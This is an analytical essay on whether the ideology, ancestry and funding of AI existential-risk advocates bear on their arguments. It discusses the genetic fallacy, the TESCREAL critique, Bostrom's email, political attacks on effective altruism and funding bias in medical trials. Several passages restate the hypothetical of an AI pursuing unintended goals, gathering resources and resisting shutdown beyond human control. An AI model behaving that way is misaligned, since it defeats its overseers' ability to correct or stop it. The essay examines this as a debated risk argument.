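# Do the ideology and funding of AI-risk advocates count against their arguments?

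## When the source of a claim bears on whether to believe it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the people who warn of it share a philosophy and depend on the same few donors, and some critics think both facts bear on whether to believe them. In the paper behind *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by the research institute DAIR, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the drive to build human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary* (2026) describes a film in which Dan McQuillan, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, argues that present-day AI rests on the same impulse as eugenics, to rank people and justify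 treating them unequally. The film places AI safety figures and billionaire funders in the same lineage. Defenders reply that only the merits of an argument count. In *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a contributor to the forum of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, and a major funder of AI safety work) asks readers to judge the argument and "not the pedigree of its proponent".

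The advocates' argument is short. Companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can, and then systems that can do them better. Their training methods do not let them control exactly which goals such a system will pursue. A system with goals its makers never intended would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. If it were capable enough, people could not stop it and might not survive.

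The defenders' reply is initially plausible because those steps don't mention any donor or philosophy. The people who call for safeguards also don't all come from one movement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) names the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis among them. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres points out that "existential risk" colloquially means extinction, while its canonical sense depends on contested values. A critic who rejects those values still has to address the claim about extinction.

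### The names of the mistake

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s and cites Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's 1934 logic textbook for its original, narrower sense of confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the history of how people arrived at it. Logicians now use the term for beliefs of every kind. Klement gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive does not make the position wrong, just as her courage would not make it right if it had cost her campaign contributions. Similarly, when an AI researcher resigns from a well-paid job to warn of extinction, the resignation is good evidence that the researcher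 is sincere, but it does not make the warning true.

Someone commits a circumstantial ad hominem when they reject an argument because of the speaker's interests or situation, as in "she would say that, her grant depends on it". Many textbooks treat the genetic fallacy as a variety of ad hominem, since looking for someone's motives usually means looking for what caused their belief.

A debunking argument is more modest. Someone who debunks a belief argues that it is poorly supported because its cause has no connection with its truth. Boudry (2021, *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, Blog of the APA) calls such a cause an "off-track process", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Guy Kahane, and gives the Ouija board as an example. People at a séance rest their hands on a cup, and it spells out words although nobody feels that they are pushing it. Psychologists have found that people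 move the cup through tiny muscle movements they are unaware of. Anyone who learns this can no longer treat the moving cup as a reason to believe in spirits.

Boudry argues that a debunker must show both that the proposed cause produced the belief and that such a cause would undermine it. Freud, for example, traced belief in God to inherited guilt over the killing of a prehistoric father. Boudry agrees that this origin would undermine the belief if Freud were right, but adds that few scientists today take the story seriously. A debunking history of AI-risk advocacy can fail on either point.

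### What an unreliable source proves

Klement sorts reasoning from origins by how the cause of a belief relates to the fact believed. If someone believes that a cat is on the mat because it is there, the belief is true, but nobody could know that this was the cause without already knowing where the cat is. It is more useful in practice to know that a belief came from a reliable process, one that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones. Looking at a mid-sized object in daylight from a few feet away is such a process, so beliefs formed that way are probably true. Some other fact in a belief's history can also support it, if that fact makes the belief likely to be true.

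Reasoning of this kind works much less well against a belief. Consulting a magic eight-ball, or believing what one wishes to believe, is a haphazard process that can produce truths as well as falsehoods. Klement remarks that the eight-ball is right half of the time. Learning that a belief came from such a process removes a reason for holding it but gives no reason to believe the opposite. To show that the belief is probably false, a critic has to show that the process is *anti-reliable*, producing falsehoods much more often than truths, or that the contrary fact caused the belief, as when mirrors make a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it. Klement thinks such cases are rare. His candidates include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

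This standard is hard to meet for AI risk. To show that the advocates are anti-reliable, a critic would need something like a scored record of their past forecasts in which failures clearly outnumber successes. Showing that their philosophy is unattractive, or who pays them, does not provide that evidence.

The source of a belief does matter when an advocate argues from the fact that people hold it. Klement calls this self-referential abduction, in which the truth of a belief is offered as the best explanation of why so many people hold it. One crude version he has heard from students is that historical Christianity must be true because whole communities have accepted the scriptures as the record of a real life. It is fair to reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the acceptance better. This reply rebuts the argument without settling whether Christianity is true, and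 it isn't a fallacy, although out of context it would look like a textbook example of one.

Some advocates argue that extinction risk must be serious because so many AI researchers report believing in it, usually citing a survey. That argument also makes it relevant why the researchers hold the belief. A critic may reply that they chose the field because they already held it, or that it makes their work feel important, and the advocates then have to defend their own explanation of the belief. The critic's reply has no force against the argument from unintended goals, which does not depend on who believes it.

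### Boudry's case against the label

Boudry would go further and give up the idea that there is a fallacy here. He grants that some appeals to origins are bad. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry publicized this when other countries considered bans. Boudry thinks this tactic fails because the evidence that smoking kills is overwhelming and does not depend on Nazi ideology. Most beliefs lack that kind of support, and for them he sees no principled line between the reasons for a belief and its causes. If a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and we then learn that he has persecutory delusions, nobody keeps taking the suspicion seriously, even though it is logically possible that the CIA is listening.

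A reader's comment under the essay raises the obvious objection that where a belief came from never affects whether it is true, with or without independent evidence, because proving a claim shows that it is true but doesn't make it true. The commenter accuses Boudry of conflating the truth of a claim with the quality of the reasoning for it, but concedes that it is perfectly reasonable to adjust probabilities for bias.

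After that concession, the remaining dispute is mostly about how much to adjust, and Boudry's examples mislead a little here because they rely on beliefs that were improbable to begin with. The CIA taps very few phones, so once we disregard the friend's word, a tapped phone is very unlikely. If the same friend says it will rain in Bergen this week, we can disregard his word and it will still probably rain. A critic and a defender could therefore agree on every fact about AI-risk advocates and still disagree about how likely extinction is once the advocates' word is set aside, because one of them began by thinking extinction about as likely as the tapped phone and the other did not.

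### The case for looking only at the argument

The most precise version of the defenders' reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the online rationalist community and the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old who each make a surprising assertion about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else is right to believe the geologist. But if both then present full and equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and the listener can follow them, the geologist's advantage shrinks to almost nothing.

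Yudkowsky explains the effect with a garden sprinkler. It runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery with a probability of 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90%, and should still say 90% on learning that it is night, because night affects the pavement only by way of the sprinkler. Knowledge of the sprinkler *screens off* knowledge of the hour. Yudkowsky supposes that truth, argument and expert opinion form a similar chain: true claims tend to have good arguments, and experts hold their opinions because they have seen those arguments. It follows that

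P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

Once a listener fully knows an argument and has checked it, an expert's opinion gives no further reason to believe the conclusion. By the same reasoning, a grant from a foundation with a stake in the conclusion gives no further reason to doubt it.

Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) qualifies the rule against judging a claim by its origin more than people who invoke the rule tend to mention. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but the dream no longer matters because experiments have settled the structure. For Yudkowsky, the fallacy is to treat a claim's origin as decisive when other justifications exist. Where the evidence is less clear-cut, he tells readers to consider the source, and he calls doing this properly the "genetic heuristic", a term he takes from a commenter. He also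 recommends that people who lose faith in a source doubt everything they learned from it, without assuming that the opposite is true. A disillusioned rationalist who followed that advice would have to reconsider AI risk along with everything else they had learned from the rationalists.

C. S. Lewis made the popular version of the complaint in the 1940s. He called the offence Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver who discovers as a small boy that it is easier to explain why an opponent is wrong than to show that he is wrong. Lewis gives the example of a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has a large sum in the bank. Somebody has to redo the arithmetic to find out whether he is right, and his psychology becomes interesting only if the arithmetic is bad. Lewis also posed a dilemma for the Freudians and Marxists of his day. If hidden motives discredit every belief, they discredit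 Freud's and Marx's too. If they discredit only some beliefs, finding out which ones takes ordinary argument about the beliefs themselves.

### Where the reader cannot redo the sum

Lewis's example is an easy case because anyone who can add can check a bank balance. Yudkowsky's geologist likewise persuades a listener who understands geology, but Yudkowsky admits that to anyone else technical arguments are "just impressive noises". The important distinction is between an argument, which the hearer can check, and testimony, which the hearer accepts on the speaker's word. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains that a liar's argument may be sound even though a liar's testimony deserves little credit. A voter who hears that leading scientists fear extinction has received testimony, even if there is an argument behind it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, whom he addresses as Robin and who is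 apparently the economist Robin Hanson, objected that people rarely present full technical cases to competent audiences, and that the arguments they do present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that most people still rely on authority more than they need to.

Some premises, too, rest on judgment that nobody can write out in full. Fallacy Files allows that the origin of a premise can matter, though the origin of the reasoning from it never does. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the case for AI doom has no standard text, and that the nearest thing to one, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. If they are right, a reader who wants to know how likely a trained system is to end up with dangerous goals is partly relying on Yudkowsky and Soares's sense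 of which analogies fit, so their leanings are relevant. Yudkowsky concedes the general point when he says that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with thirty years' experience. Nobody has that much experience with superhuman AI. The contributor who dismissed pedigree in *Red teaming existential risk from AI* draws a drastic conclusion from this sort of ignorance, arguing that a doctor reads a scan better than an eight-year-old does but may be no better at foreseeing an apocalypse.

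The most awkward limit concerns advocates who show only the evidence that favours them. Suppose a mining company hands an investor five drill cores with gold in them. All five are genuine, and the investor can assay each one. Their value as evidence still depends on whether the company drilled five holes or two hundred. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain, the source now affects which arguments reach the listener, so knowing the arguments no longer screens off the source. This can happen without anyone lying. A commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* describes a drug company's scientist who works so hard to show that a medicine does not cause one feared side effect that they never think to look for another. The reader who objected to Boudry goes further, arguing that if clever people could build an equally strong case for either side, and all of them start from their conclusion, the strength of their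 case is no evidence at all. Looking for the best opposing case may help with this problem, but checking each step of the argument will not.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of these effects. A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some risk is real, then hears a warning. The listener cannot check the reasons behind it and has only the speaker's word.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the risk is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's confidence afterwards |
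|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Expert paid to warn | 90% | 60% | about 27% |
| Someone who would warn regardless | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The last column can be worked out from 100 such cases, in 20 of which the risk is real. The independent expert warns in 16 of those 20 and in 16 of the other 80, so half of the warnings are correct. The paid expert warns in 18 of the 20 and in 48 of the 80, so 18 of the 66 warnings, or about 27%, are correct. The person who always warns does so in all 100 cases, so the listener's estimate of the risk stays at 20%.

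A listener who took the expert for independent and then learns of the payment should lower their confidence from 50% to 27%, a large drop but still above the 20% they started with. A warning could lower confidence below 20% only if it came from an anti-reliable speaker, someone more likely to warn when the risk is not real. For example, if someone warned in 30% of the cases where the risk was real and 60% of those where it was not, their warning would lower the listener's confidence from 20% to 11%. Silence from the paid expert would lower it further, to about 6%, because that expert had every incentive to warn.

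The result in the second row depends mostly on the 60%, the chance that the paid expert would warn about a risk that did not exist. A critic who shows that the expert was paid has given a reason to think this chance is higher than it would be for an independent expert, but has not yet given a reason to put it at 60% rather than 25%.

### What critics may conclude, and about whom

Critics of a source may be arguing for any of three conclusions. A *truth conclusion* is that the claim is false. This requires a source that tends to be wrong or, far more often, a fault in the argument itself. A *trust conclusion* is that the claim is less well supported than it seems. Facts about money or ideology can establish this to the extent that people were relying on the advocates' word, judgment or choice of evidence. An *agenda conclusion* is that the claim should not direct policy and money. This depends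 on values and on what else needs attention, and a critic can hold it while granting that the risk may be real. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* comes close to this view. The European campaign group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus, and it objects that talk of superintelligence draws outsized attention while existing models already need governing.

Any standard the critics set for the advocates also applies to the critics. The 2023 essay *AI Risks*, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, treats every faction in the AI debate as competing for power and resources. Barnett and his co-authors, who founded an AI company, open their attack on the doom argument by noting that critics of their work expect it to destroy the world. On the other side, Risto Uuk, who examined popular objections to the idea of existential risk from AI with Swoboda and other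 philosophers, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Readers should know about both affiliations, but they still need to assess the arguments.

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group at Boston University that includes the philosopher Joshua May, examined the incentives of AI's critics in a 2026 essay. They discount the predictions of AI executives, who profit if the public believes them, but argue that writers, artists and academics have incentives too: AI threatens their income and status, so they accept weak arguments against it. The group adds that these incentives don't refute the critics' arguments, and that professors may also best understand the institutions AI is said to be damaging. They therefore assess each argument separately. They find little support for the charge that chatbots are an environmental disaster, since by their figures a year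 of heavy use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for the average American's whole footprint. They do think the worry about human extinction deserves to be taken seriously.

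## Arguments from ideology, ancestry and religion

Gebru and Torres made the best-known attempt to judge the AGI debate by the beliefs of the people in it. Their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. DAIR presents it as an explanation of what motivates the race to build AGI, so it targets that race as much as the warnings about extinction. They drew on the writings of leading figures in the race, investigative reporting on projects and their financial connections, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism.

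TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human bodies and minds, and their first organised movement was extropianism, in the early 1990s. Singularitarians look forward to an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. Cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do good by similar methods, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres says that they needed the acronym because describing a single person kept requiring most of the labels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement and helped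 to found longtermism.

Gebru and Torres say that the ideologies in the TESCREAL bundle have four things in common: they descend from eugenics and share members, they hold that AGI will bring either utopia or apocalypse, they involve discriminatory attitudes, and they have great influence, funded by billionaires.

### An argument that needs no history

The DAIR paper also contains an engineering argument. Engineers test a product against its purpose, but a system promised for every task has no specific purpose to test against, so nobody can design tests to determine what people should and should not use it for. Gebru and Torres conclude that such systems are inherently unsafe and that researchers should build systems with a defined scope instead.

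A reader could accept this argument even if the accompanying history of eugenics were wrong. The argument does have a gap, because a developer can test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it will help someone make a weapon, without listing everything people might do with it. But good results would cover only the dangers somebody had thought of, and people who fear extinction from AI make the same complaint about safety tests.

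### Descent from eugenics

Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics, from the 1990s, whose supporters hoped to achieve the same improvement within a single generation through genetic engineering and other new technologies. They place transhumanism in that wave and say the other six movements descend from it.

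Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, objects in *Against TESCREALISM* that this argument treats guilt as hereditary. He writes that, by the same rule, having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would make him a eugenicist. He adds that the political philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, but that nobody concludes all of Rawls's ideas are worthless. Statistics is an even clearer case, because Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression largely to further eugenics, and researchers now use both methods to measure racial discrimination.

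Adelstein's objection works only against the argument from descent, but Gebru and Torres also say that the attitudes survive. They quote offensive remarks by prominent members, point to approving citations of Charles Murray, a writer on race and IQ, and note how much weight the community puts on IQ. This is evidence about what members believe now, and bears on whether they can be trusted to weigh everyone's interests fairly.

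The history does not debunk the extinction claim, because it fails Boudry's requirement that the proposed cause must actually have produced the belief. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control in the end. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. Both spoke decades before the extropians organised. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account leaves out many strands in the history of AI that do not fit it.

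The history is more useful for suggesting which premises might be weak. If the case for AI risk assumed that intelligence is a single quantity, like an IQ score with no upper limit, critics of IQ would have a good objection to it. Some popular versions do describe intelligence this way. But the argument from unintended goals doesn't need that assumption, because it requires only that systems outperform people at specific tasks that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and writing software.

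### Who belongs to the bundle

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan grants that the label picks out something real. Brennan's example is that Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay kills people AI could have helped, yet both hold assumptions that would startle most outsiders, such as that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to infer each person's beliefs from the assumptions behind a conversation they take part in. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

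In 2023 Eli Sennesh and James Hughes went further and called the whole analysis a conspiracy theory, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank with left-wing sympathies. That seems too strong, because Bostrom's institute at Oxford openly shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism and, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Andreessen for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes the milder criticism that AGI has no agreed definition and that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating the idea as more uniform than it is.

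A more serious difficulty is that Torres themself says, in the conversation with Gebru, that the accelerationists and the "doomers" want much the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. If so, the shared ideology cannot be why Yudkowsky expects extinction, since Andreessen has the same ideology and does not expect it. At most, it explains why both take superhuman AI seriously.

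The theory also does not easily account for people who came to believe in the risk late. Torres recalls that the community once struggled to interest Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning. Gebru says that Bengio was outside the bundle until he talked to the physicist Max Tegmark and then suddenly became a full believer, which she takes as a sign of religion. But an outsider might also change his mind because he found the argument convincing, and Gebru offers little evidence to distinguish the two explanations. If coming to believe in the risk is enough to make someone a convert, then being a convert is no evidence that the belief is wrong.

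### What Torres rejected, and what they kept

Torres spent years in the movement they now attack. They grew up evangelical and lost their faith, and transhumanism then filled what they call "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s they wrote about AI alongside well-known transhumanists, and they later worked on existential risk as a longtermist.

Torres gave Gebru three reasons for leaving. After reading scholars who were not white men, Torres came to see the techno-utopian future as impoverished. Torres also found that population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people, supported longtermism less firmly than Torres had hoped, and concluded from the history of utopian movements that became violent that longtermism could be dangerous. None of these reasons concerns whether people could control a powerful AI. Torres, the most prominent critic of the advocates' ideology,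 even accepts a version of their conclusion, telling Religion News Service that the best outcome of the AGI race would still leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

The attack on longtermism damages some arguments for AI safety more than others. Torres cites a longtermist estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the future. On that figure, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would be worth 10<sup>18</sup> lives, far more than the 1.3 billion people now in poverty, so practically any AI risk, however improbable, would outrank practically any present need. Gebru says that an acquaintance relayed a version of this reasoning to her from an effective altruism conference more than a decade ago.

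Brennan replies that hardly anyone rearranges their life around a one-in-a-billion chance, and that people who work on AI risk think the technology is coming soon and is quite likely to go wrong. A 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Refuting longtermism would undermine the calculation that uses 10<sup>58</sup>, but it would not affect this one.

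### Ideology and the agenda

In critical theory, an ideology is a set of ideas that makes an existing distribution of power look natural or necessary. Both true and false ideas can do this.

McQuillan's book *Resisting AI* (2022) belongs to this tradition. He argues that machine learning sorts people by statistical correlation without explaining anything about them, and that institutions short of money use the results to decide who gets help and who gets watched. He thinks this makes authoritarian politics easier, and he wants councils of workers and citizens to decide which systems to keep, if any. On this view, a safety movement that focuses on the danger from a future machine leaves the present sorting in place and presents the people who run it as humanity's guardians. Gebru and Torres similarly write that the language of safety lets companies evade accountability for harms they are already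 causing.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who studies military AI, worries about the sacred tone of the industry's promises. In Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley's vision for AI?* she warns that "having something that's sacred can enable harm". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, complained in 2024 that existential risk draws attention away from other concerns.

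These critics are arguing about which harms should get attention, so calling their arguments a genetic fallacy misses the point. But they still have to show, among other things, that concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured people's worries, so they don't show whether concern about extinction diverts grants or ministers' time from present harms.

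The other burden is harder to escape, because how much of the agenda a risk deserves depends partly on how probable it is. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual, since people will put AI ahead of climate change if they expect it to threaten extinction within thirty years, and otherwise won't. This understates how much values matter. The canonical sense of existential risk that Torres criticised in Truthdig includes the loss of a future in space, and people who never wanted that future have no reason to make sacrifices to protect it. They do have a reason to make sacrifices to avoid being killed, and how much they should sacrifice depends on how likely that is.

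### Religions and cults

Torres calls the bundle a secular religion, arguing that it promises immortality and a paradise without suffering, offers resurrection to people who have their bodies frozen, and ends in a judgement by AI. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, agrees and considers the bundle more influential than most actual religions.

Resemblance to a religion does not make a forecast false. Warnings about nuclear war also feature universal destruction and a call to repent. The comparison would matter more if it showed that people believe in the risk because the belief meets an emotional need, and Torres's own history is some evidence that transhumanism can meet one. But a need for hope explains belief in digital immortality better than belief that everyone will die, although people who predict doom may enjoy feeling important. Technological optimists can sound religious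 too. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) finds a religious tone in Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology, which repeats "We believe".

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the method to the critics and traces their talk of end-times belief to Christian and political disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. Anyone who rejects a position because of such ancestry would have to reject both sides.

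Andreessen made the cruder charge in April 2026. On the day somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". This accusation is about who is responsible for violence, and its fairness doesn't depend on whether the danger from AI is real.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the most careful version of the cult comparison in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He imagined people in strange robes coming to the door to say that a UFO will arrive in two years. One response is to engage with their reasons, which Cegłowski called the inside argument. Another is to dismiss them, however clever their reasons are, because they live in a remote compound and speak in eerie unison. He called this the outside argument, and thought it counted against AI risk because of the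 idea's grandiosity and the beliefs about nanotechnology and eternal life that accompany it. He also offered inside arguments, such as that great intelligence need not bring great ambition, citing a brilliant roommate who mostly lay on the sofa.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist, had already supplied a justification for this kind of refusal in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013. He described finding the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky convincing, then finding a rebuttal equally convincing, then returning to Velikovsky's side and being persuaded again. He concluded that in fields he did not know, a convincing argument was hardly evidence, because he would have found a false one convincing too, and that it was sensible to stay with the consensus. He noticed that even the cleverest people he knew declined to live by certain arguments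 they could not refute, including Bostrom's argument that we probably live in a computer simulation.

In the worked example's terms, Alexander had found that he was about equally likely to meet a persuasive case for a claim whether or not it was true. That gives readers who cannot check an argument's steps a reason not to trust it just because it is persuasive, but it gives little reason for distrust to a machine-learning researcher who can check them. Alexander also thought it good that some specialists take strange arguments seriously.

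The outside argument rests only on how the claim and its supporters look, so it also has to be revised when that changes. In 2016 the supporters were a small group with odd interests. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were issuing loud warnings, and a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. None of this shows that the warnings are right, since company heads have commercial motives and the public is no authority on machine learning. But it does mean that the claim no longer looks like the belief of a sect.

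### Bostrom's email

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for AI risk to a wide readership. In 1996, as a student, Bostrom emailed the extropians' mailing list that Black people are more stupid than white people, and wrote that he liked that sentence and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike Black people but that others would hear the sentence as hatred, which he illustrated with a racial slur.

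Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He repudiated the email as "disgusting" and said it had not represented his views even at the time. On whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, he said only that the question was outside his expertise, and many readers thought this evasive. Oxford, his employer, condemned the language and investigated. According to Bostrom, the university told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

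The email gives readers a reason to be careful when relying on Bostrom's judgement about human intelligence, including where *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for it. The email is also evidence for Gebru and Torres's claims about attitudes among the extropians, and it may reasonably affect whether anyone wants Bostrom's help in deciding what sort of future to aim for. But it does not bear on the claim that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a version of that argument in 2008, and readers can check it without trusting him or Bostrom.

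### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 the Trump administration also used the argument from ideology, though it wants the United States to win the race to AGI, which Gebru and Torres want to stop. After several AI leaders called for a slower pace, a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, said the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". President Trump told the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". His former AI adviser David Sacks also made an accusation about funding.

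Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes officials casting effective altruists (EAs) as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported that the president's allies were making Dario Amodei the face of fear about AI. Torres had also called Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Many of its early staff and funders had ties to the movement, but Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

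Officials went straight from describing the believers to a conclusion about whether their beliefs are true, which the description does not support. Gebru and Torres mostly avoid this step. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a survey in which about 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left. That may explain why the movement makes a convenient target, but it has no connection with how trained systems behave. Within weeks, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, attacked the same movement from the left, as a philosophy that Silicon Valley's elite embraced because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

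The movement's defenders also used this sort of argument. In October, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, answered a White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families". Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, cites $1.4 billion directed to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, which is a fair reply. He also brings up Trump's approval rating, which is as irrelevant to the dispute as the politics of effective altruists.

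The administration does have one argument that does not depend on who is giving the warning, which is that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. Whether precautions are worth that drawback depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the officials offered only the word "hoax" on that question.

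## Arguments from funding and commercial interest

Researchers have measured the effect of funding on findings most thoroughly in medicine, where many trials address similar questions and most reports list their funders. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies sponsored by others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as the others and drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often (relative risk 0.83, though from only six papers).

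If half of the independent studies favoured a drug, a relative risk of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in 100 industry studies did. Even if bias produced all 14 of the extra favourable results, the other 50, nearly four in five, would have come out the same way without the sponsor. Someone who learns that the manufacturer paid for a study should therefore give the finding less weight and examine how the researchers reached it, but has no reason to conclude that the drug doesn't work. Examining the methods may not be enough, because a company can run a flawless trial against a weak rival drug, and Lundh and colleagues found that the standard checks for bias did not explain the difference between industry and independent studies.

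More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found the same pattern among heavily cited trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials when industry was the only funder and 80% when it shared the cost. But the direction of the bias is not always obvious. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies reported larger benefits when they had no industry funding. A company may well want cautious estimates from animal studies before it pays for trials in people.

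AI risk has no equivalent of those 8,000 trials, so nobody can calculate how much a grant shifts an opinion about extinction. The medical evidence supports a general suspicion of paid findings, but how strong that suspicion should be depends on what the particular funder stands to gain.

### Extinction as advertising

Some critics say AI companies warn of extinction for commercial gain, because the warnings make their products sound powerful and may distract people from what current systems do. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that complained of "fearmongering narratives" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

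*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested the claim about attention, conducted in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic risk, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated the harms AI could cause. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

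Reading headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably reduce their concern about present harms. The strongest sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. However, participants read only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news.

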